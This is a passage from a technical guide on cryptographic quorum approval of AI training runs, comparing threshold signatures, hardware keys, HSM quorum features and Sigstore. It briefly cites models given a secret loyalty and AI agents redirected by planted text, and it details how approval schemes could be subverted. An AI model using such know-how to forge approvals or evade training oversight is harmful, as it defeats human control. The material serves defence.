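They can stop a signature, however. Every approver who starts a session has to finish it honestly, because the weights λᵢ depend on exactly who takes part. If the head of safety sends a wrong number, the total fails the verifier's check. The coordinator can then find the culprit by testing each response separately:

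```
zᵢ·B = Dᵢ + ρᵢ·Eᵢ + c·λᵢ·Pᵢ
```

This works only if the coordinator knows who sent each message, so it needs authenticated connections to the approvers. If the head of safety doesn't answer, the coordinator has to detect that by other means. Either way, the remaining two approvers cannot reuse the responses they already sent and must start again with a third colleague and fresh nonces. Connolly and colleagues mention another protocol, ROAST, that keeps signing possible despite such disruption.

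Separate signatures avoid this difficulty. An approver in Tokyo can sign on Monday and one in London on Tuesday, and neither needs to know who the third approver will be. If a signature is missing, the run has to wait, but the signatures already collected can still be used.

A dishonest coordinator can also send the approvers a manifest they did not mean to approve. If it sends them different manifests, their challenges differ and the combined signature is invalid. But if it sends all three the same bad manifest and they respond without checking it, the protocol produces a valid signature. Connolly and colleagues recommend that each participant check the message before responding, so that it does not sign whatever arrives.

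FROST rejects a list that contains the same participant number twice, so a single share cannot count as two. As with separate keys, though, it can't tell whether one person holds two different shares. The laboratory has to check this when it distributes the shares. The verifier can't check it later because the signature doesn't show which shares were used.

### Who makes the key

Connolly and colleagues describe key generation by a trusted dealer, who picks *s* and the polynomial, sends each approver a share over an encrypted channel, and must then erase everything. The approvers can check part of this work. The dealer publishes each coefficient of the polynomial multiplied by *B*. In the example, these are 5·*B* and 3·*B*, and person 3 confirms that

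```
14·B = 5·B + 3·(3·B)
```

If all approvers see the same published values and all their checks pass, their shares lie on one polynomial and will work together. No check can show that the dealer has erased the secret *s*, and a dealer who kept a copy could approve any run alone for as long as the verifier accepts *P*. The laboratory could run the dealer's program inside a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses keys without revealing them, but would then have to trust the device and whoever loaded the program.

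Distributed key generation removes the dealer. Each approver secretly picks a polynomial, publishes the coefficients multiplied by *B*, and sends every colleague one point on it. Each approver adds up the points received, including one from their own polynomial. Suppose the three people in the example pick

```
f₁(x) = 9 + 2x
f₂(x) = 6 + 12x
f₃(x) = 7 + 6x
```

The sum is 22 + 20*x*, which modulo 17 is 5 + 3*x*, the same line as before. Person 1 receives 11, 18 and 13, which add up to 42, or 8 modulo 17. Each person gets the same share that the dealer would have sent, but no one has seen the 5, because each person knows only one of the three constants.

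Generating the key without a dealer takes more organisation. All five approvers have to take part, confirm that they have seen the same published values, and settle any complaint about a wrong point before anybody uses the key. RFC 9591 does not specify the procedure, so the laboratory would need a separate specification and software for it. The effort is worthwhile if the laboratory has chosen a threshold signature for its security, because with a dealer everybody would again have to trust a single person.

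Separate signatures need neither procedure. Each approver makes a key alone and hands over only the public half.

### Who signed, and who can prove it

A FROST signature looks the same whichever three approvers made it. If a training run produces a model with a secret loyalty, investigators can establish that at least three shares were used, but not whose. Boneh and Komlo, in *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability*, call such schemes private and contrast them with accountable ones, in which the signature identifies every signer and no quorum can frame another. In their example, a bank requires three of five executives to authorise a transfer, the same threshold as the laboratory's, and will want to know which three authorised a fraudulent one. They call separate signatures the "trivial" accountable scheme and note that it is widely used, for instance in Bitcoin transactions that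 need several signers.

The FROST coordinator could log each approver's response, which would be useful against an approver acting alone. But three colluding approvers can combine their shares to recover the whole polynomial and compute the other two shares. In the example modulo 17, persons 1 and 3 can work out that person 2 holds 11. They could then run the protocol in person 2's name and put the result in the log. The log is therefore least reliable when approvers collude, which is when investigators would want it most. With separate signatures, three colluders still can't sign for a fourth approver.

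Privacy can be useful when several machines share a web server's key. In this example from Boneh and Komlo, a private scheme hides from an attacker how many machines to break into and which are online. Approvers who fear for their jobs might also prefer that the chief executive not see their names. FROST gives them little protection, because the signers are visible to the coordinator, which runs on the company's own systems. A laboratory that wants to hide its approvers from outsiders can simply keep its manifests and signatures private.

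**Size** hardly matters here. One Ed25519 signature is 64 bytes, so FROST saves 128 bytes over three separate ones. That saving is negligible for a laboratory that approves a few dozen large runs a year, though it is valuable on a blockchain, where thousands of computers store every transaction.

Separate signatures are also easier to audit. An auditor who has the manifest, the three signatures and the trust list can repeat the count with ordinary software. A valid FROST signature proves only that somebody used the key behind *P*. It does not show that the rule was three of five rather than one of five, or that no dealer kept a copy of the key. To check those facts, the auditor has to rely on records of how the approvers generated the key, perhaps years earlier.

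FROST is most useful when the laboratory cannot easily change the verifier. Two of FROST's variants produce signatures that any standard Ed25519 or Ed448 verifier accepts. If a device's firmware has room for one public key and one signature, the laboratory can require a quorum to produce that signature without altering the device. This might matter for the proposal by Sastry and colleagues to put the lock in the AI chips, since a manufacturer could not easily replace the verifier in chips it has already sold.

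### Replacing approvers and refreshing shares

Suppose the head of research leaves for a competitor. With separate signatures, the laboratory deletes key-A from the trust list and adds the successor's key. The old key stops working at once, even if the former head kept copies. This is secure only if the procedure for editing the list is secure.

With a threshold signature, the approvers can change their shares without changing *P*. To refresh the shares, each approver picks a random polynomial whose value at zero is 0 and sends every colleague one point on it, and everyone adds their points to their old share. If the polynomials in the example add up to 4*x*, the line 5 + 3*x* becomes 5 + 7*x*, and the shares 8, 11 and 14 become 12, 2 and 9. Persons 1 and 3 can still recover the secret, because 10 × 12 + 8 × 9 = 192, which leaves 5 when divided by 17. A thief who stole person 1's old share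 and later steals person 3's new one computes 10 × 8 + 8 × 9 = 152, which leaves 16 instead of the secret.

If shares are refreshed regularly, a thief must steal enough of them between one refresh and the next, rather than collecting them over years. A related procedure, resharing, divides the same key among a new set of approvers or changes the threshold.

Both procedures depend on people erasing their old shares. The former head of research still has one point on the old parabola. If two other old shares survive on forgotten backups, the three together give the same *s*, and the verifier will accept signatures made with it. Three old shares are still enough even after the quorum is raised from three to four. To be certain that old shares are useless, the approvers would have to generate a new key and replace *P* in the verifier, which is as much work as changing a trust list.

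A threshold scheme also lets approvers change their membership without the verifier's owner knowing. Any three of them can compute a valid sixth share and give it to someone else. This is convenient when a verifier is hard to reach, but the board would no longer control who has a vote.

### Threshold signatures that identify signers

Boneh and Komlo propose a compromise called TAPS. It hides the signers and the threshold from the public, but whoever holds a secret tracing key can find out who signed. In outline, the signers make an accountable signature, encrypt it, and attach a zero-knowledge proof that the encrypted text contains a valid signature. The proof reveals nothing else about the signature, which can be decrypted with the tracing key. The organisation can make the scheme fully accountable by publishing this key or fully private by destroying it.

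That general construction is inefficient, so Boneh and Komlo also built two practical versions from Schnorr signatures. By their formulas, a signature from the simpler version with five approvers contains 9 curve points and 15 numbers. At 32 bytes each, these take up 768 bytes, four times the size of three separate Ed25519 signatures. A small group would therefore choose TAPS for its privacy, since it doesn't save space. For larger groups, the other version produces much shorter signatures than the simpler one.

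Somebody must hold the tracing key, and later work criticises this part of the design. *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability via Secretly Designated Witnesses* objects that nothing restrains the tracer, so it adds witnesses to the tracing. *Decentralized Threshold Signatures with Dynamically Private Accountability* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2024) objects to the centralised structure and to the trust placed in both the tracer and the party that combines the signatures. The laboratory's chief executive could look up every vote if they held the tracing key. The board member could hold it instead, or the approvers could split it among themselves. TAPS might suit a laboratory that publishes its approvals but doesn't want to tell thieves whose keys to steal. Otherwise, separate signatures provide the same accountability with much simpler software.

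### Which signature algorithm to use

As of December 2026, Ed25519 and other elliptic-curve schemes are a poor choice for a new system using either method, though until recently they would have been the obvious one. On 2 December the US National Security Agency urged operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. It cited discoveries by AI companies that affect some cryptography now in use. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the advisory and Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who told readers to assume that the problem concerns anything using RSA or elliptic curves. British officials confirmed the discovery but saw no immediate threat.

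Three days later, Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The statement does not name the affected algorithms. It says that the findings do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency, and that both companies will move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027.

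Every version of FROST in RFC 9591 uses elliptic curves, and Connolly and colleagues state that post-quantum security is not one of its goals. An attacker who could compute a signing key from a public key would have to do so once to defeat FROST and three times to defeat separate Ed25519 signatures. The difference adds little protection if computing each key takes few resources.

A spy can record an encrypted message today and read it when an attack becomes available, but a forged approval is useful only while a verifier still accepts the algorithm. The laboratory is therefore safe if it switches algorithms before forgery becomes possible. Its archive needs more care, because anybody could then fabricate an approval from 2026, and a real signer could deny having signed a genuine one. Before forgery becomes possible, the laboratory should use a new algorithm to re-sign the hashes of its old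 manifests and signatures.

RSA, an older scheme that many security devices still support, depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Weis (2026) reports in *RSA-896* that he and the AI model Claude factored an 896-bit challenge number on 19 September 2026. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that the work used idle GPUs and that 2048-bit keys remained out of reach of ordinary computers. An attacker may not need to factor the key. TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (2026) describes a forgery technique that is practical against 1024-bit keys and lowers the estimated security of 2048-bit and 4096-bit keys in some uses. In November, AI agents from Google DeepMind made attacks on 1024-bit keys cheaper still, but Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to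 Attack* that keys of 2048 bits and more were secure. The December warnings are newer than all of these assessments, so the laboratory should not enrol RSA keys of any size.

A signature scheme labelled post-quantum can also turn out to be weak. HAWK was a candidate in NIST's search for further post-quantum signatures. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced an attack that significantly weakened it, and the HAWK team withdrew the algorithm, as Wetmore (2026) recounts in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*. No production system was using HAWK, but a laboratory that had adopted it early would have had to replace every approver's key.

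The natural replacement for Ed25519 is ML-DSA, a signature scheme that NIST has already standardised. Its security depends on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In November 2026 Anthropic shared a new quantum algorithm against the type of lattice that ML-DSA uses. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that it does not break lattice-based cryptography. CIRG, a group of cryptographers who review such incidents, found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the algorithm needs vastly more computation against ML-DSA than older attacks, which are already far from practical. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest version. The group still expects improvements. It advises choosing the highest security level an application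 can support, combining schemes that rest on different mathematics, and building systems in which one algorithm can quickly replace another. Otto (2026) also treats the ability to switch as the real measure of readiness in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*.

The laboratory can easily follow this advice if it uses separate signatures. Each approver could sign every manifest twice, once with ML-DSA at its highest security level and once with SLH-DSA, another NIST standard, which relies only on hash functions. SLH-DSA signatures are slow to make and large, up to about 50 kilobytes, but three of them are still tiny compared with a list of training data. An attacker would have to break both schemes to forge an approval.

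The verifier must then require both signatures from each person. If it accepted either one, an attacker could forge an approval by breaking only the weaker scheme. If it counted keys instead of people, two approvers with two keys each would count as four, and the run would start with one approval missing. The verifier should also take the algorithm for each key from the trust list and never from the envelope, where an attacker could specify an old one.

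Post-quantum threshold signatures are much less mature. In FROST, the approvers can add their responses together. In ML-DSA, the signer has to discard any attempt whose numbers are too large, because they could leak information about the key. This makes ML-DSA harder to split, since several approvers would have to check a joint result without revealing the discarded attempts to one another.

In January 2026 NIST issued a call for threshold schemes, and by November the project page listed 60 previews, which are plans for full submissions. They include FROST, three threshold versions of ML-DSA named Mithril, Quorus and TALUS, and two hash-based designs, Haystack and TALH. The Mithril and TALUS teams report that patents or pending patents may apply. Another preview, Kettle, is a threshold version of HAWK, and its team presented it after HAWK's designers had withdrawn HAWK.

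NIST had not yet confirmed when teams must deliver specifications and working code. Brandao and Peralta (2026), in *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*, say that public analysis will follow and lead to a report, which may recommend further steps. The call therefore does not promise a standard. A laboratory that wants a post-quantum quorum now can use separate ML-DSA signatures. If it needs a single signature, it must choose between FROST, whose elliptic curves may not withstand quantum computers, and a new design that few outsiders have tried to break.

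## Keeping signing keys in hardware

An approval can be trusted only as far as the approver's signing key is secure. To protect these keys, the laboratory would adapt hardware already used in fields such as payments, software releases and web certificates.

### Four places for a key

The cheapest place to keep a signing key is a file on the approver's laptop. *Approvers*, a guide from Securosys, a Swiss manufacturer of hardware security modules (HSMs), calls this the simplest and least secure method. Any program running under the approver's account can copy the file without the approver noticing. A passphrase helps only until malware records the approver typing it. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a 2025 case in which malicious versions of the Nx software package took 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines, partly by using AI tools on those machines to search for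 secrets. Approver keys should also be out of reach of the AI agents that staff run on their machines, because an outsider can redirect an agent with planted text, as Chepuri and Srivastava's robot tests showed in 2026.

A security key is a small device that plugs into a laptop or phone. It creates the signing key internally and has no function for exporting it. It signs only after its owner touches it and, if the software requires it, enters a PIN. A thief needs both the device and the PIN, or has to trick the owner.

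The security chip in a phone can do the same job, but a copy of the key may also exist elsewhere. Securosys recommends its own phone app to most customers. The app stores the approver's key in the phone's chip, but an HSM generates the key and a company server keeps an encrypted copy as a backup. Anyone who can use the server's encryption key might be able to recover an approver's key, so Securosys advises customers to require a quorum to use the encryption key too. The laboratory can avoid this problem by having approvers create their keys on their own devices.

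A cloud key service keeps the key in the provider's hardware, so approvers have no device to lose. The service signs for any account that the customer's access policy allows. But an administrator who can edit the policy can let another account use the key, and an attacker who controls the staff login service can pose as any approver. The laboratory also has to trust the provider's operators.

An HSM usually sits in a server room and holds many keys. People and programs log in to request signatures. The HSM protects the keys from copying, but it signs whatever an authorised caller sends. AWS's *Generate a signature with the ECDSA mechanism in CloudHSM CLI* describes an option for sending only a hash, from which the HSM can't determine what the manifest permits. A thief who has an approver's login can get their own manifest signed. Once the thief loses access, they can't make new signatures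 because they have no copy of the key, but the laboratory must still cancel any they have already made.

| Where the key is | Who can use it | Who can copy it | Who can reset access to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop file | Any program running as the approver; the laptop's administrators | Anyone who can read the file | Nobody, if the file has a passphrase |
| Security key | Whoever has the device and the PIN | Nobody, by design | Nobody; a reset erases the key |
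| Cloud key service | Every account that the access policy allows | Nobody at the laboratory | Whoever can edit the access policy |
| HSM | Every person or program with a valid login, or a quorum of them | Holders of backup or export rights | The HSM's administrators |

A replacement key counts only after somebody adds its public key to the trust list, no matter where the approver keeps the private key. A reset in a cloud service or an HSM is harder to notice because it lets somebody else use a key already on the list, so the list doesn't change and the signatures look genuine.

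An approver should enrol by creating a key in front of a colleague and signing a fresh random number with it, which proves that they hold the signing key. The colleague then compares the hash of the public key on the approver's screen with the hash in the trust list. The laboratory might also refuse keys that are not in hardware. Ganesan proposes four levels of assurance for AI agents' keys, from software keys at level 0 to keys in protected hardware that also isolates the agent's code at level 3. The laboratory could apply a similar scale to approvers and require at least level 2, dedicated security hardware.

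### Signing a manifest with a passkey

A passkey is a signing key that websites accept instead of a password. It can be stored on a security key or a phone. When somebody logs in, the website sends a random number called a challenge, and the device signs it together with its own data, including a counter and two flags. The flags show whether the user was present and whether the device verified them, for instance by PIN or fingerprint. The browser supplies the website's address, so a fake site cannot use a passkey that belongs to the real one.

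The laboratory can turn a login into an approval by replacing the random challenge with the manifest's hash. Ganesan uses this method in a design, not yet fully built, for letting people sign limited permissions for AI agents. It works with existing devices, because a device signs any challenge in the same way. If the laboratory keeps the DSSE envelope, the calculation is

```
challenge    = SHA-256(DSSE string containing the manifest)
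client data  = type of request, challenge, website address
signed bytes = device data ‖ SHA-256(client data)
```

where ‖ means that the second item follows directly after the first. An ordinary DSSE verifier would reject the result, because the device has signed these bytes and not the DSSE string itself. The approver's software therefore has to send the device data and the client data along with the signature. The verifier checks that the challenge equals the hash it has computed from the manifest, that the address is the laboratory's approval site, and that both flags are set. Only then does it test the signature. A login server prevents replays by choosing a new challenge every time. Here the challenge stays the same for a given manifest, so the verifier has to rely on the manifest's one-time number.

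Approvers should not use the passkey that signs their approvals to log in to the approval site. A manifest's hash looks just like the random number normally sent as a login challenge, so an attacker who controlled the site could send the hash instead. The approver would then approve a run while believing they were logging in. Using a separate passkey for approvals, registered to an address that the laboratory uses only for that purpose, prevents this.

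The device does not display the manifest. A security key normally has no screen, and a phone's prompt typically shows only the name of the website and the account. In Ganesan's design, software shows the approver a plain-language version of the permission before they sign, so the approver has to trust the software.

Ganesan recommends passkeys that stay on one device. Some phones and browsers copy passkeys between a user's devices through an online account, and anyone who takes over the account may obtain the keys. Another drawback is that passkeys have mostly used elliptic curves. Until the approvers have devices that support ML-DSA, the laboratory could require each approver to sign twice, once with a passkey and once with an ML-DSA key stored in a file. A thief would then have to copy the file and either steal the device or break the elliptic curve. If elliptic curves are broken, only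 the key in the file would protect the approval.

### A quorum for administration or for every signature

HSM makers use "quorum" and "M of N" for two different designs. With an administration quorum, several people must agree before anyone can unlock the HSM, add a user or change a rule. One program can then sign a thousand manifests without asking them again. With a per-use quorum, several people must agree each time a particular key signs, so only this design requires them to approve individual jobs. A supplier could truthfully tell the laboratory that an HSM with either design "supports three of five".

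Under a per-use quorum, the approvers send their approvals to the HSM, which counts them and then makes one signature with its own key, here called the start key. The verifier checks a single signature, as it would with FROST. Unlike a FROST key, the whole start key exists in one place, inside the HSM, and the quorum depends on the device's software and administrators. The laboratory needs a start key only where it would otherwise need a threshold signature, because the verifier already counts the approvers when they sign separately.

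### Quorum approval in AWS CloudHSM

CloudHSM is a service through which AWS, Amazon's cloud business, rents out groups of HSMs. Its admins manage users but not keys, and its "crypto users" create and use keys. It offers both kinds of quorum, in five separate services:

| Service | Kind of quorum | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| user | Administration | Creating and deleting users; changing passwords and login keys |
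| quorum | Administration | Changing the quorum values |
| cluster | Administration | Settings for certificates that identify connecting machines |
| key-management | One key | Encrypting a key for export and importing it again; sharing it; changing its attributes |
| key-usage | One key | Signing |

Only the key-usage quorum could approve a training run. Deleting a key is not on the list of operations that require a quorum, so a single user may be able to delete the start key and halt the laboratory's training.

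To approve a manifest in this way, the laboratory would go through these steps:

1. **Register the approvers.** For an admin, AWS's *Register a user's token-sign quorum strategy using CloudHSM CLI* gives a command that takes a public key and a token signed with the matching private key. AWS uses one key for both quorum approval and multi-factor login, so turning on multi-factor login for a crypto user also registers that person as an approver.
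2. **Create the start key** with a usage value of three and share it with all the approvers. AWS's *Generate a symmetric AES key with CloudHSM CLI*, which shows the same kind of setting for an encryption key, allows a maximum value of eight and requires at least as many users as the higher of the key's two quorum values. The key's owner counts as one of them.
3. **Issue a token.** The requester asks the HSM for a small file that stands for the request.
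4. **Sign the token.** Three approvers sign it with their own keys, outside the HSM.
5. **Submit the approvals.** The requester sends the signed token with the data, and the HSM checks the approvals before it signs.

Step 2 also needs a management value, which is the number of users who must agree to manage the key. In AWS's example, two users together can use the key, but four must agree to manage it. If the laboratory required three people to sign but only two to manage the key, those two could share the start key with a new user, or perhaps export it.

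A token does not seem to be tied to one exact operation. AWS's example token from an older tool contains an identifying number, a type of service and the name of the user who requested it. Once other admins have signed a token for user management, its holder can create a user, delete one or change a password. The token works only once and expires when the holder logs out, but the approvers' signatures do not determine which of the three operations the holder performs. AWS's current signing command takes the data and the approved token as separate inputs, and AWS mentions no check that they belong together. Without such a check, an engineer could collect three approvals for a harmless manifest and have the HSM sign a different one. The laboratory can test this by getting approval for one manifest and submitting the token with another. If the HSM signs the second manifest, the token allows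 one signature on whichever manifest its holder submits.

A per-use quorum offers little protection against an admin unless user management has a quorum too. According to AWS's *Reference for CloudHSM CLI commands*, admins can change anyone's password. According to AWS's *user change-mfa token-sign*, they can also replace another user's login key and quorum key together, and they need approval only if the quorum value for user management is above one. If the value is one, a single admin could give three approvers new passwords and keys, then approve any manifest in their names.

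The laboratory has to raise the administration values in the right order, because AWS does not allow the value for user management to exceed the value for changing quorums. Admins would first raise the value for changing quorums from one to three and then do the same for user management. Each change requires at least the current number of approvals. Admins also have to guard the cluster's backups, because an attacker with access to an old one might use it to restore an earlier quorum value. AWS suggests this method to customers who switch on a quorum by mistake in the older tool.

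Routine maintenance can also weaken the scheme. An approver who changes their password loses their registration. If three of the five changed their passwords in the same week, nobody could start a run until one of them had registered again.

AWS's examples keep the approvers' signing keys in ordinary files, and AWS's *Rotate keys for users with MFA enabled for CloudHSM CLI* tells users to replace an old key with a new RSA key pair. A laboratory that followed these examples would keep its start key in expensive hardware but its approvers' keys in files on laptops. The approvers' keys would also use RSA, which the laboratory should no longer adopt. The start key has a similar problem, because the signing commands in AWS's reference cover RSA and elliptic curves but no post-quantum scheme.

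CloudHSM may also be awkward to connect to a launcher. JordiCJ, a customer on AWS's forum, wanted to build quorum approval into a product, with an understandable way for users to approve operations and auditors to observe them. AWS's CloudHSM team replied that the two standard programming interfaces had no reasonable way to handle quorums and that customers mostly treated approval as a manual task. AWS was then working on new functions for custom applications, so the laboratory should check what the current software supports.

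### Luna and Securosys

Luna HSMs, made by the French company Thales, apply the quorum to logging in. Thales' *Multifactor Quorum Authentication* describes USB devices called PED keys, which hold the login secret for a role. A hand-held reader sends the secret directly to the HSM, so malware on a nearby computer can't record it. The HSM can split one secret across as many as 16 PED keys and require a minimum number of them. Under a three-of-five rule, three holders insert their PED keys in turn, with no key counted twice, and the HSM combines the parts.

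The colour of a PED key shows its purpose. Blue ones are for administrators, and black ones are for the officer who manages and uses the signing keys. Red ones define which HSMs may exchange copies of keys. Backing up a signing key to another HSM takes the secrets on both the black and red PED keys, and the laboratory could require a quorum for each secret.

A Luna login still doesn't approve a particular manifest. Thales' activation setting keeps the quorum's login active and lets programs sign with an ordinary password until the HSM restarts or loses power. Another setting preserves the login through outages of up to two hours. Three people might therefore meet once and leave a program able to sign for months. If the laboratory turned activation off, the holders would have to gather for each login, but the login still wouldn't specify the job. Thales' *Per-Key Authorization API* describes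 a separate feature that can give a user sole control of a key, which might suit five approvers who each keep a personal key in a shared HSM.

Securosys attaches the quorum to the key itself. Under Securosys' *Authorization Policy*, a key can have four rules, for using it, changing its policy, blocking it and unblocking it. Each rule lists one or more groups of approvers with a quorum for each group. It can also include a delay before the permission becomes active and a time limit after which it ends. For its start key, the laboratory might choose:

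| Operation | Approvals needed | Earliest time after the request | Latest time after the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the key | 3 of 5 | 24 hours | 7 days |
| Change the policy | 4 of 5 | 7 days | 14 days |
| Block the key | 1 of 5 | At once | No limit |
| Unblock the key | 4 of 5 | At once | No limit |

The one-day delay gives an approver who disagrees time to block the key before it can sign. The other four can overrule a block, so one approver cannot stop training permanently. The week-long delay on policy changes gives the laboratory time to notice an attempt to weaken the rules.

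Mistakes in such a policy are easy to make. An empty rule requires no approval, so if the laboratory left the rule for policy changes blank, the other three rules could be changed without approval and would protect nothing. A rule may also list several alternatives, any one of which is enough, so "three of five approvers, or the head of security" lets the head of security approve alone. Customers have to attach a policy when they create a key, because they cannot add one later.

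Every group within an alternative has to approve, so the laboratory can require approval from both people and software. A program could check that each manifest is complete and within its limits, while three people judge its purpose. Securosys points out that a program approving alone on an insecure server is no better than having no quorum. It recommends adding a human reviewer or running the program inside the HSM, where nobody can change it without the HSM's security officer.

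Of the three manufacturers, Securosys comes closest to supporting approval of individual jobs. An application requests a signature, which, according to Securosys, becomes available only when a quorum of approvers has approved the request. The laboratory should still confirm that the text each approver signs includes the manifest's hash. The HSM normally takes only the public key from an approver's certificate and ignores any expiry date, so a former approver whose certificate has expired can keep approving requests until somebody removes the key from the policy. The HSM also ignores an approver for five minutes after a failed approval signature, so an attacker who can submit false approvals might be able to delay an urgent run.

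### The key ceremony for the DNS root

A key ceremony is a scripted meeting at which several people create or use an important key in front of witnesses. The best-known ceremonies protect the root of the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of names. ICANN, which coordinates the DNS, keeps the root's main signing key in HSMs at two sites, one in California and one in Virginia. Each site has seven crypto officers, all volunteers from the internet community, and at least three of them must attend before an HSM there can sign.

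The ceremony normally takes place four times a year. ICANN keeps the HSMs and the officers' credentials in separate safes, inside numbered tamper-evident bags, and the participants check the numbers against the records of the previous ceremony. The computer that controls the HSM has no network connection. ICANN publishes the script and streams the ceremony online. Before the file is signed, a representative of Verisign, which maintains the root's data, reads out its hash, and the people in the room compare it with the hash on the screen.

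Three officers at one meeting use the main key to sign the keys that Verisign will use for daily work on the directory over the following months, so one meeting covers many later signatures. The laboratory can't delegate in the same way without giving up control over individual runs, and it starts too many large runs to bring people to a guarded room for each one. A ceremony is better suited to creating the start key or enrolling the five approvers, who can then sign manifests on their own devices.

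## Signing with staff identities through Sigstore

The approvers could also sign without keeping any keys. Sigstore, an open-source project of the Linux Foundation, lets people sign software with the account they already use to log in at work. According to Sigstore, three large software distributors, Homebrew, PyPI and Maven Central, adopted its signatures between May 2024 and January 2025. Using it to approve training runs would be new. The laboratory would not have to issue or replace keys, but anyone who controlled the login service could approve runs in other people's names.

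### From login to signature

*Identity-Based Signing Shifts, Not Solves, Usability* (2026), which examines five systems of this type, finds that they typically have four components. In Sigstore they are

- the identity provider, which logs staff in and vouches to other systems for who they are;
- Fulcio, a service that issues certificates;
- Rekor, a log of signatures;
- a signing tool, such as Cosign, on the approver's computer.

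Suppose the head of safety wants to approve a manifest. Sigstore's *Threat Model* and Sigstore's *Security model* describe the following sequence:

1. **Log in.** The head of safety logs in through a browser. The identity provider returns an identity token, a short signed message that contains the head of safety's email address. The token follows OpenID Connect, the standard behind buttons such as "Log in with Google".
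2. **Make a key.** The signing tool creates a new signing key and public key. It keeps the signing key in memory and never writes it to disk.
3. **Get a certificate.** The tool sends the token and the public key to Fulcio. Fulcio checks the token, then issues a certificate that links the public key to the email address and the identity provider. It also publishes the certificate in a log of its own.
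4. **Sign.** The tool signs the manifest with the new key.
5. **Record the signature.** The tool sends the manifest's hash, the signature and the certificate to Rekor, which adds them to its log and returns a signed timestamp. The tool no longer needs the signing key and discards it.

The key is useful only for as long as the certificate lasts, which is a few minutes according to Red Hat's *Keyless Signing*.

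The verifier then checks that Fulcio issued the certificate and published it, that the email address and identity provider are on the trust list, and that the signature matches the manifest. It also checks that Rekor recorded the signature while the certificate was valid, because the certificate will normally have expired before the run starts. If the certificate was valid from 9:00 to 9:10 on Monday, a signature that Rekor recorded at 9:02 still counts on Friday, but one recorded at 9:30 does not.

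### How a transparency log works

Rekor is a transparency log, a record to which people can add entries but from which nobody can silently remove them. It hashes the entries, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash, the root, covers the whole log. For four entries with the hashes h₁ to h₄, this gives

```
root = H( H(h₁, h₂), H(h₃, h₄) )
```

This structure is a Merkle tree. To prove that the third entry is in the log, Rekor supplies h₄ and H(h₁, h₂). The verifier combines them with h₃ and checks that the result matches the root, which Rekor has signed. For a log of a million entries, the proof needs only about 20 hashes.

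Rekor can also prove that a new root extends an earlier one, unless someone has changed or removed an old entry. Programs called monitors keep the old roots and request this proof. Monitors must also compare roots with each other, because a dishonest operator could show the verifier one version of the log and the approvers another.

### What the laboratory would have to trust

With Sigstore, the trust list contains email addresses instead of public keys, so an approver who loses a phone doesn't need a new entry. A thief who steals an approver's laptop finds no signing key on it. When the head of research leaves, closing their account also stops them from signing, although the laboratory should still remove the address from the list in case somebody reopens the account.

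In exchange, the laboratory has to trust several services that play no part when approvers sign with their own keys. The table applies Sigstore's analysis to the laboratory's five approvers:

| What the attacker controls | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|
| One approver's account | Cast one vote |
| The identity provider that serves all five | Cast all five votes |
| Fulcio | Issue certificates in any name and so cast all five votes |
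| Fulcio's log of certificates | Block new certificates or make genuine ones look invalid |
| Rekor | Make a late signature look timely, or deny that a genuine one exists |
| The root keys that tell verifiers which Fulcio and Rekor to trust | Replace both services and so cast all five votes |

Sigstore warns that a valid signature does not show that the signer was entitled to use the account. Any other kind of signature has the same limit.

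### Requiring three of five identities

One Sigstore signature represents one login, so something has to count the signers. The laboratory's own verifier could do this by matching certificates to names, as it would match keys to names. If the laboratory runs its training jobs on Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers on a cluster, it could also use Kyverno, a program that refuses jobs that break a written policy. The relevant part of a Kyverno policy would look like this:

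```yaml
attestors:
- count: 3
  entries:
  - keyless: {subject: "person-1@lab.example", issuer: "https://login.lab.example"}
  - keyless: {subject: "person-2@lab.example", issuer: "https://login.lab.example"}
  - keyless: {subject: "person-3@lab.example", issuer: "https://login.lab.example"}
  - keyless: {subject: "person-4@lab.example", issuer: "https://login.lab.example"}
  - keyless: {subject: "person-5@lab.example", issuer: "https://login.lab.example"}
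```

In each entry, the subject is the approver's email address and the issuer is the identity provider. According to Kyverno's *verify images*, "count" sets how many entries must pass. If "count" is not set, all five must pass.

Kyverno's *Sigstore* shows that an entry can also contain a wildcard, such as one that accepts every address at a company. If the laboratory used such wildcards, any employee could vote, and a single signature might satisfy several entries. Each entry should therefore name one exact address, and no approver should have two addresses on the list.

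Kyverno's best documented rules check container images, which are only one part of what the approvers need to sign. Kyverno's *verify manifest integrity* covers signature checks on the files that describe Kubernetes jobs. Kyverno has supported these checks since version 1.8, with the same "count" setting. The sample policy would be dangerous to copy, however. It ignores the field for the number of running copies so that other teams can change it, and in a training job that field might determine how many machines the run uses. It is also in audit mode, which reports a bad signature but lets the job start.

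Kyverno stores the result of a successful image check for 60 minutes by default, so a job might still start up to an hour after an approver withdraws a signature. The laboratory can turn off this storage. It would still need its own software to reject one-time numbers that have already been used and to add up accelerator-hours.

The "count" setting belongs to Kyverno's older type of policy. Kyverno's *image validating policy* describes the newer type, which also accepts Sigstore identities, but a laboratory that switches to it should test that two signatures still fail and three pass. Connaisseur, another Kubernetes tool, has a similar setting for the minimum number of signatures, according to Connaisseur's *sigstore cosign*. The in-toto framework has thresholds too, but Sigstore's *Frequently asked questions* describes in-toto's support for Fulcio certificates as future work.

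### One administrator with five accounts

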